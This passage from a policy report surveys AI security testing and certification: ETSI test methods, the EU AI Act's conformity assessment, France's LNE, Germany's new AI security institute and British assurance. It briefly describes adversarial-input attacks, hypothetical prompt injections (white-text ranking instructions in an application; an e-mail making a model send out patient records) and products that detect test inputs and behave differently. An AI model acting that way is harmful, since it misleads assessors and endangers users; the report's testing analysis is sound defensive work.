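This check covers manipulated inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning, attacks on the privacy of training data and model misuse to future work, although the software pillar requires makers to include AI-specific threats in their risk analysis. For a buyer concerned about a backdoor, the certificate currently offers good record-keeping but little direct testing.

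### Security tests in two ETSI reports

Two reports from ETSI, a European standards organisation, fill in more of what a security tester would do. Neither sets a pass mark.

ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) treats security as a combination of good model behaviour, ordinary information security and safeguards against exploitation. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, wrote it with the University of Göttingen and Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, according to the institute's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*.

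Testers compare the model's accuracy on clean inputs with its accuracy on noisy, shifted or deliberately manipulated ones. They assess information security by trying to break into the system, reviewing who can access the model and the data, and checking the encryption. They also check physical protection, because an attacker may be able to bypass the model by removing the camera that supplies its inputs.

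Testers check the safeguards between the attacker and the model. They feed the product malformed inputs to see whether it rejects them, and check whether its monitoring raises an alarm during an attack. They also check whether the outputs reveal more than users need. For example, a lock that outputs an exact similarity score, rather than just yes or no, could help an attacker improve a disguise.

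Limits on the number of attempts also matter. If a model wrongly accepts 0.1% of random faces, someone who submits 1,000 different faces has about a 63% chance of at least one match. So a rate that looks excellent for visitors at a door can be poor for a model that anyone can query over a network.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) explains in more detail how to design the tests, judge the results and decide when to stop testing. It covers only the ML component, so testers still have to examine how that component works with the rest of the product.

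Judging the results is hard because nobody knows the right answer to every possible input. Testers can deal with this by using metamorphic or differential testing. In metamorphic testing, they use a known relation between inputs. If the camera recognises a nurse, it should still recognise her when the picture is slightly darker, and testers can check this for thousands of pictures without labelling each one. In differential testing, they give the same input to two systems and investigate where the answers differ. This can miss errors that both systems share.

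Other techniques search for inputs that fool the model. Some mutate ordinary inputs and observe how the model's output changes. Others start from an input the model handles correctly and look for the smallest change that makes it fail. ETSI (2024) distinguishes techniques that need full knowledge of the model from those that need none. Testers without access can estimate the information they need from the model's outputs or practise on an imitation of the model, as attackers do. Full access still helps. ETSI rates the quality of the manipulated inputs, which depends on how close they stay to the originals, as "very high" for several full-knowledge techniques and no better than "high" for any technique that attacks the unknown model directly.

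The report also warns testers to check that a product does not recognise the test inputs and behave differently for them. Because an attack on one model often works on others, ETSI considers it worthwhile to build a database of manipulated inputs so that each laboratory does not have to start from scratch. A dishonest maker could prepare more easily for a shared database, so testers would be wise to keep some inputs secret.

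Testers cannot easily tell when such testing is finished. For ordinary software, they often measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Researchers have invented similar measures for neural networks, such as the share of artificial neurons that the tests have activated. ETSI advises against relying on these measures alone, because research found only a limited connection between coverage and robustness. Testers can instead measure how far an input can be changed before the answer changes, and set a target for this before testing begins. For large models, calculating this exactly may take too much computation.

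The security tests do not produce a figure comparable to "below 1% with 95% confidence". The hospital needs both the statistical result and the testers' account of what methods they used, what access they had and how long they spent, and it should not combine the two into a single score.

ETSI has since moved from methods towards requirements. Its European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* appeared as a draft in September 2025 and in a national edition in 2026.

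### The Fraunhofer catalogue and an art installation

Few outsiders have tried out any of these audit catalogues. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) attempted to certify a real application. TÜV AUSTRIA had not published its catalogue in full, so they used the public AI Assessment Catalog from Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS, which covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

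Their subject was RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam watches the viewer's face, a model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The model came from EmoPy, an open-source project, and had only about 15,600 parameters. EmoPy's developers had stopped working on it years earlier, though the lead developer answered some questions.

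The researchers first described the system, its boundaries and its life cycle. They then rated the risk in each of the six areas and examined two of them, reliability and fairness, in depth. They could check the model's design, the composition of its training data and the published test results. They assumed the installation had used EmoPy's standard model because they could not establish which one it was.

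The system passed on neither reliability nor fairness. On reliability, the model performed well enough within its narrow purpose, but the documentation was incomplete and nobody had properly tested the model's robustness. The researchers considered it certifiable after improvements. On fairness, the developers had not defined which groups to compare or how, and the researchers judged the system not certifiable without significant further work.

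The trial provides little evidence about security, because the researchers rated that risk as low and did not pursue it. This was reasonable for a film, where a wrong answer changes only the plot. The same face-reading technology at the door of a drug store would need a much higher risk rating.

The catalogue had thorough questions and clearly separated the model from the surrounding system, but it was slow to use, with several near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer. For a security tester, its most serious shortcoming is its reliance on documents. EmoPy's code was open and short enough to read, but the catalogue never required anyone to examine it. Autischer and colleagues note that this can suit makers who want to keep their code secret. It also means that good documentation can hide a badly built system. The researchers thought a more technical catalogue, such as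 TÜV AUSTRIA's, could supply some of the missing guidance.

An abandoned art project is hard to assess with any catalogue. In a normal certification, the auditors would have sent their findings to the developers, who could have supplied the missing documents and repaired the system. A national institute that examines a product without its maker's help would face much the same problem, and often would not have the source code. It could still put 299 strangers in front of the camera and run the attacks that need no inside knowledge, but it could not complete most of a catalogue that depends on the maker's records.

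## Who must assess AI systems under the EU AI Act

No law requires TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate, so a maker that dislikes the catalogue can go without the certificate. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require an assessment before a company may sell a "high-risk" AI system in the EU. The "provider", the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, usually does this assessment. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the provider assesses its own product.

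### From the law to the CE mark

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which an AI system can be high-risk. Its use may appear in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Or the system may be part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that another EU law already requires an outside body to assess.

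The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document the design, keep records, inform users and allow for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. After the conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark, which gives the system access to the EU market. If a notified body took part in assessing an Annex III system, the body's identification number follows the mark. A hospital that sees no number on such a system can assume that the provider assessed it alone.

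The mark does not protect the provider from liability for a defective product, as Jacobs and colleagues point out.

### Ranking applicants and searching for faces

Suppose the hospital buys two AI systems. One reads applications for nursing jobs and ranks the applicants. The other uses cameras in the entrance hall to search passing faces for people on a list of known thieves, which makes it a remote biometric identification system. (Data protection law may forbid a hospital to use such cameras, but that is a separate question.)

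The camera over the drug store's door probably belongs to neither high-risk category. The Act exempts systems that only confirm people's identity to let them into a building or room. If the exemption applies, the camera needs no conformity assessment under the Act, even if it recognises faces poorly.

The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, which specifies who assesses the systems listed in Annex III. Harmonised standards are European standards that set out the Act's requirements in technical detail, and common specifications are the Commission's substitute for them.

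| System | Provider fully applies the standards or specifications | Standards are missing, or provider applies only part of them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranking | Provider | Provider |
| Remote biometric identification | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
| Emotion recognition | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |

The provider of the ranking system follows a procedure called internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It reads its technical documentation to judge whether the ranking system meets the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as documented. It may hire an outside tester, but the procedure gives that tester's approval no special status.

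An applicant might attack this system by submitting a document with an instruction to rank him first, hidden in white text on a white page. The provider is responsible for finding out whether this works. If another company supplied the language model, the amended rules, reproduced from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give.

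The provider of the hall cameras may choose any notified body, but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. This stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable result, though it can still look for a lenient body before applying. If the police or an immigration or asylum authority will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

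### What a notified body may demand

Before a notified body can assess AI systems, a national authority must verify its competence and report the body to the Commission and the other member states, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*. Accreditation bodies across Europe recommend that a notified body be accredited as a product certifier, because it examines a company's technical documents as well as its management.

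The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body full access to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system, where its task requires it. The notified body can also ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out suitable tests itself.

Access to the trained model is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of checking compliance and then give reasons for its request, and trade secret law still applies. Leaving the model until last works well enough for checking whether the training photographs resemble the hospital's visitors. It suits security testing less well, because testers can imitate the strongest attackers only if they have the model itself, and the provider could object that the testers have not yet tried everything else.

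For independent testing, the notified body may also need photographs or records that the provider has never seen. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, raised this need in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Team-NB thought the planned European Health Data Space could help, but did not expect it to be fully running when the high-risk duties began.

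If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. It then audits the provider periodically, has access to its premises and may repeat tests. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain the model before applying again.

The provider must also report any change that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider described it in advance and the first assessment covered it. The provider of the hall cameras could plan for the system to keep learning from new images as long as its error rate stays below a stated limit. This exception is more practical than TÜV AUSTRIA's strict rule on model changes, but it is safe only if the notified body checks that the permitted changes are narrow.

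### Cybersecurity under Articles 15 and 42

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. It names poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality, which covers much of Vassilev and colleagues' list. But it requires only measures "appropriate" to the risk. It does not specify how many disguises the hall cameras must withstand or how long a tester should spend trying to fool them, so assessors will have to work that out from standards or their own judgement.

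Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate under a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act and the Commission has published a reference to that scheme. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers.

Because of that limit, the shortcut currently has little practical value. A certificate like Hikvision's under the EUCC, the scheme for ordinary IT products, would support a presumption about the hall cameras' login and video connection, but not about their face recognition. No scheme specifically for AI appears to exist. The Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026, but it needs the agreement of Parliament and the member states and does not appear to have become law.

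In July 2026 the EU confirmed another route in the AI Act itself. Under a new paragraph of Article 42, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the maker's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act shows the protection Article 15 requires. The maker must therefore still address attacks on the model, but can use the same evidence for both laws. This route is likely to matter sooner than certification, though the Cyber Resilience Act also lets makers of many ordinary products assess their own products.

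### Deadlines, standards and designated bodies

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the duties will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

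If the provider puts the ranking system on the market before December 2, 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Cooley reads this rule as covering a whole type and model, so the provider could go on selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A private employer could use an older system for much longer. It is unclear whether retraining the model would count as a significant design change.

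The main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared that month. The others are still in development and include a framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285, which will set out the evidence and checkpoints for each assessment, according to the German technology association VDE.

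A provider gains a presumption of conformity only from standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Even if the Commission cited the quality management standard, that would not let the provider of the hall cameras assess its own system, because self-assessment under Article 43 depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as data quality and cybersecurity. If the duties applied today, this provider would need a notified body.

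It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated for AI, although *Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list. National preparations began late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the deadline of August 2, 2025, some member states had not formally named the authorities responsible for the Act. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late national frameworks for conformity assessment also made compliance more burdensome than expected.

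A notified body can assess only the kinds of AI system it is designated for. The new rules give separate codes to remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and to models that process text, images or sound. Applicant ranking has no code because it does not require a notified body. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices have until January 28, 2028, to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the duties for those products begin.

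### The dispute over self-assessment

Jacobs and colleagues write in their own name, but they work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would have more work if the Act required more outside assessment. Their criticism is still persuasive. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management once, and nobody from outside later checks whether it follows its procedures. A single check establishes little about a system that keeps learning or whose decisions nobody can fully explain, because much depends on how the company reacts when the system starts to behave differently.

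Jacobs and colleagues also found gaps where the Act relies on older product laws. An AI component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the older law requires an outside assessment of that product. Medical device law usually requires one for dangerous devices, but exempts nearly all custom-made ones. Diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient is therefore exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties if it was custom-made for that patient. Jacobs and colleagues observe that the older laws mostly date from before anyone expected such products to contain AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, had already traced much of the draft Act's wording to a 2008 decision on product rules.

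The Omnibus has since closed one gap in the original Act, which did not always require an assessment of quality management for AI in regulated products. The Commission's first draft added this assessment but dropped the technical examination, so in some cases an assessor could have approved the organisation without examining the system. Jacobs and colleagues argued that both checks were necessary, and the final law requires them. But it also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and left it to machinery law.

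The rules guarantee little work for independent testers. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body. Even their providers will be able to assess their own systems once the standards are complete, provided they apply them in full. Progress on the standards could therefore reduce outside testing. Laboratories that are not designated as notified bodies can still sell tests to providers, but providers are not required to buy them.

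The argument for self-assessment is that there are too few competent assessors. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. In October 2025, *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but they would also have to carry out the assessments.

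The other part of the defence is cost, since most EU companies are small and a provider that needs a notified body has to pay it. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. This reduces the paperwork but not the testing, because hall cameras from a small company need to be tested on as many faces as those from a large one.

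The shortage is a good reason not to require outside assessment of every ranking system in 2027. It is a weaker reason never to require it, because laboratories will not train staff for work that no customer has to order. The Commission could start with one area, such as employment, and announce the date years ahead. Small providers would still need help with the fees, or they might leave the market to larger ones.

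### Self-certifying an emotion reader

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) shows more clearly how much a conscientious provider can find out on its own. It follows up on the failed certification of the film installation RIOT. The researchers could not repair the abandoned EmoPy model, so they rebuilt it, assessed their copy with the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved it and assessed it again.

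The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions 53.88% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the result looked tolerable for an art project. Technical tests then showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above an even split. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four choices. The earlier document review had not revealed this low confidence.

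The researchers enlarged the model, added a third collection of photographs and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They used software to label the faces by gender, race and age so they could compare groups. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the system now met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

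The testing clearly improved the model, but the pass is less convincing. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 45.61%. The researchers accepted this because they found no more training data for that group and older people were not the film's main audience. They wrote that other uses would require a solution. They also treated higher confidence as a sign of reliability. If the 78.7% covers all the model's answers, its confidence is now higher than its accuracy justifies. An outside assessor would have had less reason to accept these two points, but might still have done so.

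The researchers did not have time to assess security, and they state that their exercise does not amount to compliance with the Act. A self-assessment would not have been sufficient for this kind of product anyway. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, so a company selling the system for a permitted use would need a notified body to assess it until the standards are available.

### The EU's testing facilities

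The EU also funds testing and experimentation facilities, where developers can try out AI products before selling them. There are facilities for health care, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. The EU and the participating countries share the cost of setting them up and running them, and developers may pay for individual services.

TEF-Health's *AI Act compliance for health AI* offers developers of medical AI help with testing, validating and documenting their systems. A small company could use such a facility to test under clinical conditions that it could not afford to create itself. But the facility works for the developer, and its report is evidence for the developer's file. The company must still assess its own system or go to a notified body, as the Act requires.

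### When the Commission tests for itself

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act. Their developers do not need a notified body or a CE mark for the model. The Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards for these models and refers developers to a code of practice. According to European Parliament Research, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

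The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It may evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it is investigating risks that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. According to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, only the Commission can fine the developers of these models. Its testers therefore do not depend on developers cooperating voluntarily. But the Act does not require an evaluation before release, and a model that passes one receives no certificate.

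The two systems overlap when one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk product based on it. The Commission's AI Office supervises most such products. If the product needs an outside assessment, as the hall cameras would at present, the provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the tests to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately for poor work. It should therefore have less reason to be lenient than a notified body chosen by the provider would.

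## A public laboratory's certificate in France and a planned institute in Germany

The AI Act leaves most assessments to providers and notified bodies, but France and Germany also want their own technical expertise, and both have built on existing bodies. In France, the national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, certifies how companies develop ML products. In 2026, Germany started an AI security institute with staff from two federal agencies. The institute's announced tasks do not include issuing certificates.

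### A state laboratory with paying customers

LNE belongs to the French state, but its legal form, a public establishment of an industrial and commercial character, lets it sell services much as a company does. The state supports its work on national measurement standards. Customers pay for tests and certificates, and LNE quotes a price to each applicant.

According to LNE (2025), by early 2025 LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics over more than 15 years, or roughly 100 a year. One evaluation may be a single run on a test set or months of work with a robot, so the total is hard to compare with the NTC's few long examinations. LNE still has far more practice with learned models than the NTC.

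LNE does the work in its Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Laboratory. It also builds large collections of labelled test data, which may be its most useful asset. A laboratory with its own photographs could test the hospital's door camera on faces the manufacturer has never seen.

According to the trade publication ActuIA, a government-commissioned report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani proposed making LNE "the competent authority for the evaluation of artificial intelligence". LNE now describes itself as the only organisation in France that offers both testing and certification for AI.

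### Four stages and a yearly audit

In 2020, LNE formed a working group of developers, evaluators and users to write a standard for AI development, and it consulted the public on the draft in 2021. The standard applies to products based on machine learning, including those that combine it with rules written by experts. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* divides the requirements into four stages. The table lists them and adds what each might involve for the door camera.

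| Stage | What the maker must do | Example for the door camera |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Turn needs, laws and standards into specifications | State how often the camera may admit a stranger |
| Development | Train a version that is ready for evaluation, using data of good quality | Record where the photographs came from and who labelled them |
| Evaluation | Check the system against the specifications before deployment, with defined protocols and measures | Fix the number of strangers and the pass mark before the test |
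| Maintenance | Keep the system within its specifications during use | Notice when accuracy falls because people wear masks |

LNE audits the applicant before issuing the certificate, again after 12 and 24 months, and for renewal after three years. It uses the same cycle for certificates under ISO 42001, the AI management standard. For those certificates, a reading committee comes between the audit and the decision, according to *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, a listing by agrifoodTEF, the EU's testing facility for farming and food.

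The first company to obtain the process certificate was Axionable, a French consultancy. It had belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, as ActuIA reported. This was not improper, since standards bodies routinely rely on companies, which know what is practicable. But a buyer may reasonably give less weight to a certificate held by a company that helped write the standard.

Other holders include the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole and the road builder Colas. In testimonials on LNE's website, the three companies say the certificate helped them prepare for the AI Act, gave them a competitive advantage or reassured potential customers. These are good reasons to buy a certificate, but not evidence that the products became more secure.

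### A good process can produce a bad camera

Delaborde (2023) explained in a presentation for LNE that the certificate is meant to guarantee that the maker designed the product correctly, not to certify the AI product itself. The standard sets no requirements for particular functions, so it contains no maximum error rate for a door camera, for example.

Suppose the manufacturer specifies that the camera may admit up to 5% of strangers. Its engineers document their data, test the camera properly and measure a rate of 4%, which meets the specification, so an auditor may have no reason to object. But if 20 strangers a day try the door, the camera will let in about four of them every five days. Conversely, a disorganised company may have an excellent model that it bought from somebody else.

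A process certificate has one clear advantage over TÜV AUSTRIA's because it can remain valid after retraining without fresh approval. A manufacturer that releases a new model every month will release 36 during the three years, and LNE's certificate can cover the process used to make all of them.

One solution Patel discusses for products that change is to approve the process and also examine samples of what it produces. LNE's certificate provides only the approval. LNE also sells product evaluations, so a hospital could ask bidders for both the certificate and a recent test report on the version they are offering. Requiring both would be much better than requiring either alone.

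The certificate is weaker on security. LNE lists performance, regulation, confidentiality and ethics as the customer requirements a certified developer can meet. It mentions robustness elsewhere, but an auditor cannot tell from records whether printed glasses fool the camera.

LNE's marketing also blurs the difference between process and product. LNE says on its website that suppliers can use certification to "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems", which goes further than Delaborde's description. In the Colas testimonial, a manager speaks of certifying the company's product, Infracare. A hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to read the certificate more carefully than a manager at a certified company does.

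### INESIA

On January 31, 2025, France inaugurated INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that France chose this arrangement instead of creating a separate legal entity.

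France could therefore start without hiring new staff or finding a new building. But the four members have other duties, which compete with INESIA's work for people and money.

The combination could be valuable for products like the door camera. ANSSI knows how to organise attacks on products, but it excludes biometric authentication from its short CSPN evaluation because it has no established method for evaluating it. LNE has long measured how well models recognise images. Together they could develop the missing method, and ANSSI could then decide whether to certify such products. Until then, LNE's process certificate and ANSSI's product certificates do not cover the camera's main function.

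### The German BSI's criteria for AI in the cloud

The German BSI worked on AI long before the new institute existed. Its teams study particular systems, such as traffic sign recognition, and general methods, such as neural networks. With the TÜV association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, the BSI holds a yearly workshop on auditing AI systems where safety or security is critical. It has also issued guidance with foreign partners. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a presentation by its AI specialist Kühn, lists guidelines on developing secure AI systems (2023) and integrating AI into industrial equipment (2025), among others.

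The closest German counterpart to LNE's standard is the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue, or AIC4, which the German BSI published in 2021. It applies to cloud services that use machine learning. Its criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, and build on the BSI's older catalogue for ordinary cloud services.

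The German BSI leaves checks against AIC4 to independent auditors. The cloud provider hires the auditor, who writes a report for the provider to show its customers. The auditor may examine only whether the provider's controls are suitable at one point in time, or also whether they worked over a period of months. A hospital should ask for the longer examination, because a well-designed control is of little use if nobody operates it.

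AIC4 would apply to the door camera only if the camera sent its pictures to a cloud service for comparison. In that case the report could be useful, because the hospital's own testers would have no access to the model.

### The decision of June 2026

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on June 8, 2026, to create an AI security institute. The institute is to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models and work with foreign partners on common standards. It is also to review laws for use in a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

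A few months earlier, Anthropic had delayed the release of its model Mythos because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the German government initially had no access to it, although the BSI was in contact with the company. A national institute would not have changed Anthropic's right to refuse access, but it might have given the company a more obvious partner to share the model with.

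The institute began as what the government calls a virtual institution. The German BSI deals with cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur with broader safety questions, including the possible loss of control over powerful systems. This two-agency core was already working in early August, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute officially started in Berlin on August 31, without a ceremony (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026).

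Nearly everything else is undecided. In late October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The institute's seat is in Berlin only for the first phase. Saarland, which wanted it in Saarbrücken and offered to pay its rent for a time, intends to try again to host it in the second phase.

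Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, asks for €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that. The yearly sum is about seventy times what Zug plans to give the NTC. The German institute would do different work, however. It is to examine the most capable AI models, and there is no proposal for it to test door cameras. The budget is also only a request, made by an industry that would benefit from the research.

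### Pay and legal form

German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. That would make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest setting up the institute as a limited company wholly owned by the federal government.

Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when compelling reasons justify higher pay. It can also carry over 30% of its yearly federal funding into later years and move the money between approved purposes. This would help an institute that had to drop one line of tests and start another within weeks.

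Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that these freedoms come from SPRIND's law, not from its being a company. The company form also would not make the institute independent of the government, which, as sole owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch, an associate professor of international relations at the University of Birmingham, asks for different protections, namely stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The government could write these into the founding law whatever legal form it chooses.

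### When the testers find a danger

The institute has no regulatory powers and will depend on developers to let it test unreleased models. The agencies behind it do have such powers. The German BSI enforces information security rules, and the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates the supervision of AI systems in Germany and oversees products that previously had no supervisor, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

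Pralle and colleagues fear that developers will be reluctant to share confidential information with such an institute, because the Bundesnetzagentur might use the information to ask the European Commission to take action against them. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

Wählisch has the opposite worry, that the institute may do impressive research without changing anything if no authority has to act on a serious finding. He wants Germany to settle in advance who can demand a correction, and when the authorities and the public must learn of a danger.

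The two proposals conflict. Suppose the testers discover that a hidden instruction in an e-mail can make one company's model send patient records to a stranger. Under Pralle and colleagues' suggestion, the Bundesnetzagentur would learn that some models have this weakness, but not which model German hospitals should stop using. Wählisch's concern seems more serious here. Germany could copy the 90-day disclosure procedure that BACS and the NTC use for software flaws, so that a developer would know the conditions before handing over its model. Some developers might still refuse, but promising permanent silence would be a large concession to make for their cooperation.

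The virtual structure makes any such rule harder to trust, because the institute and the supervisors currently share the same two employers. This has not made the German BSI noticeably timid. *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that the agency's president, Claudia Plattner, publicly criticised the leading AI companies in October 2026 for neglecting security.

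### What the TÜV association wants

The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision of June 2026 and demanded a close link between research and practice. In November it went further and called for independent tests of frontier models instead of trust in their makers, according to *Frontier-KI* in *manage it*. Its members sell inspections and certificates, so they would gain from better test methods developed at public expense, and even more from a requirement to use them.

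The demand is still sensible. A method that works only on the institute's own computers will not help a hospital, and the inspection companies know what a customer can supply and what an auditor can finish in a week. But the companies could steer the research towards tests that are cheap to sell. The institute could reduce this risk by publishing its methods, so that a university or a competing laboratory could try them and show where they fail.

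Researchers from several German institutions and Oxford had drawn up their own concept for a German institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against simply adding another centre. He wants an umbrella organisation that connects the authorities, industry, science and the bodies that write standards. He has an interest in the outcome, since research centres like his would probably do some of the work. But his warning is relevant because two German agencies and the European Commission's AI Office may all examine the same models.

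### Who writes the test and who issues the certificate

LNE both develops the requirements and issues the certificates. In Germany, different organisations do these jobs for AIC4, and the new institute's role is only to develop requirements.

| | LNE's process certificate | AIC4 | German AI security institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops the criteria or tests | LNE, with a working group | German BSI | The institute |
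| Who examines | LNE | An auditor | The institute |
| What is issued | A certificate from LNE | The auditor's report | Findings, mainly for the government |
| Who pays the examiner | The applicant | The cloud provider | The federal government |

Because LNE employs its own auditors, it can see directly where developers misunderstand a requirement or satisfy only its wording, and correct the standard. The German BSI has to learn this from auditors who work for other organizations.

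LNE has a conflict of interest because it earns money from each applicant, and a stricter standard could mean fewer applicants. It also helps companies prepare. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* offers explanations of the requirements and a trial audit before the real one, "to optimise your chances of success". For the AI Act, LNE offers to help companies document their systems so that a notified body can approve them more easily. State ownership makes LNE less dependent on profit than TÜV AUSTRIA's joint venture, but an auditor may still find it awkward to fail a customer a colleague has coached.

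Outsiders can judge whether LNE's requirements are too easy because LNE publishes its standard, which TÜV AUSTRIA has not done in full. To let them judge how strictly the auditors apply those requirements, LNE would also have to publish how many applicants fail and why.

In Germany, separating the writing of the AIC4 criteria from the auditing does not remove the conflict of interest. The BSI has no financial reason to write lenient criteria, but the auditor has a reason to apply them leniently, because the cloud provider chooses and pays the auditor. Only the new state-funded institute is free of this pressure both when setting criteria and when applying them, though it needs the consent of the companies whose models it wants to test.

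## Private AI testing markets in Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore want private firms to test the AI products that an ordinary hospital buys, such as chatbots and cameras, whereas Germany's institute will concentrate on the most capable AI models. The British and Singaporean governments publish guidance, try to make competent testers easier to find and spend some money to get the market started. The company that built or uses an AI system chooses a tester and negotiates the fee. The schemes are voluntary, so a company can usually decline to have its system tested.

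### Four obstacles in the British roadmap

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in September 2025, put the British assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024, with more than 524 companies and about 12,500 employees. Independent testers made up a relatively small part of that market. DSIT thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fell, though a ministry promoting an industry is likely to be optimistic.

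DSIT named four obstacles, beginning with quality. A hospital that wants to hire someone to test its door camera cannot easily tell a good tester from a bad one, which is the same used-car problem it has with the camera itself. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

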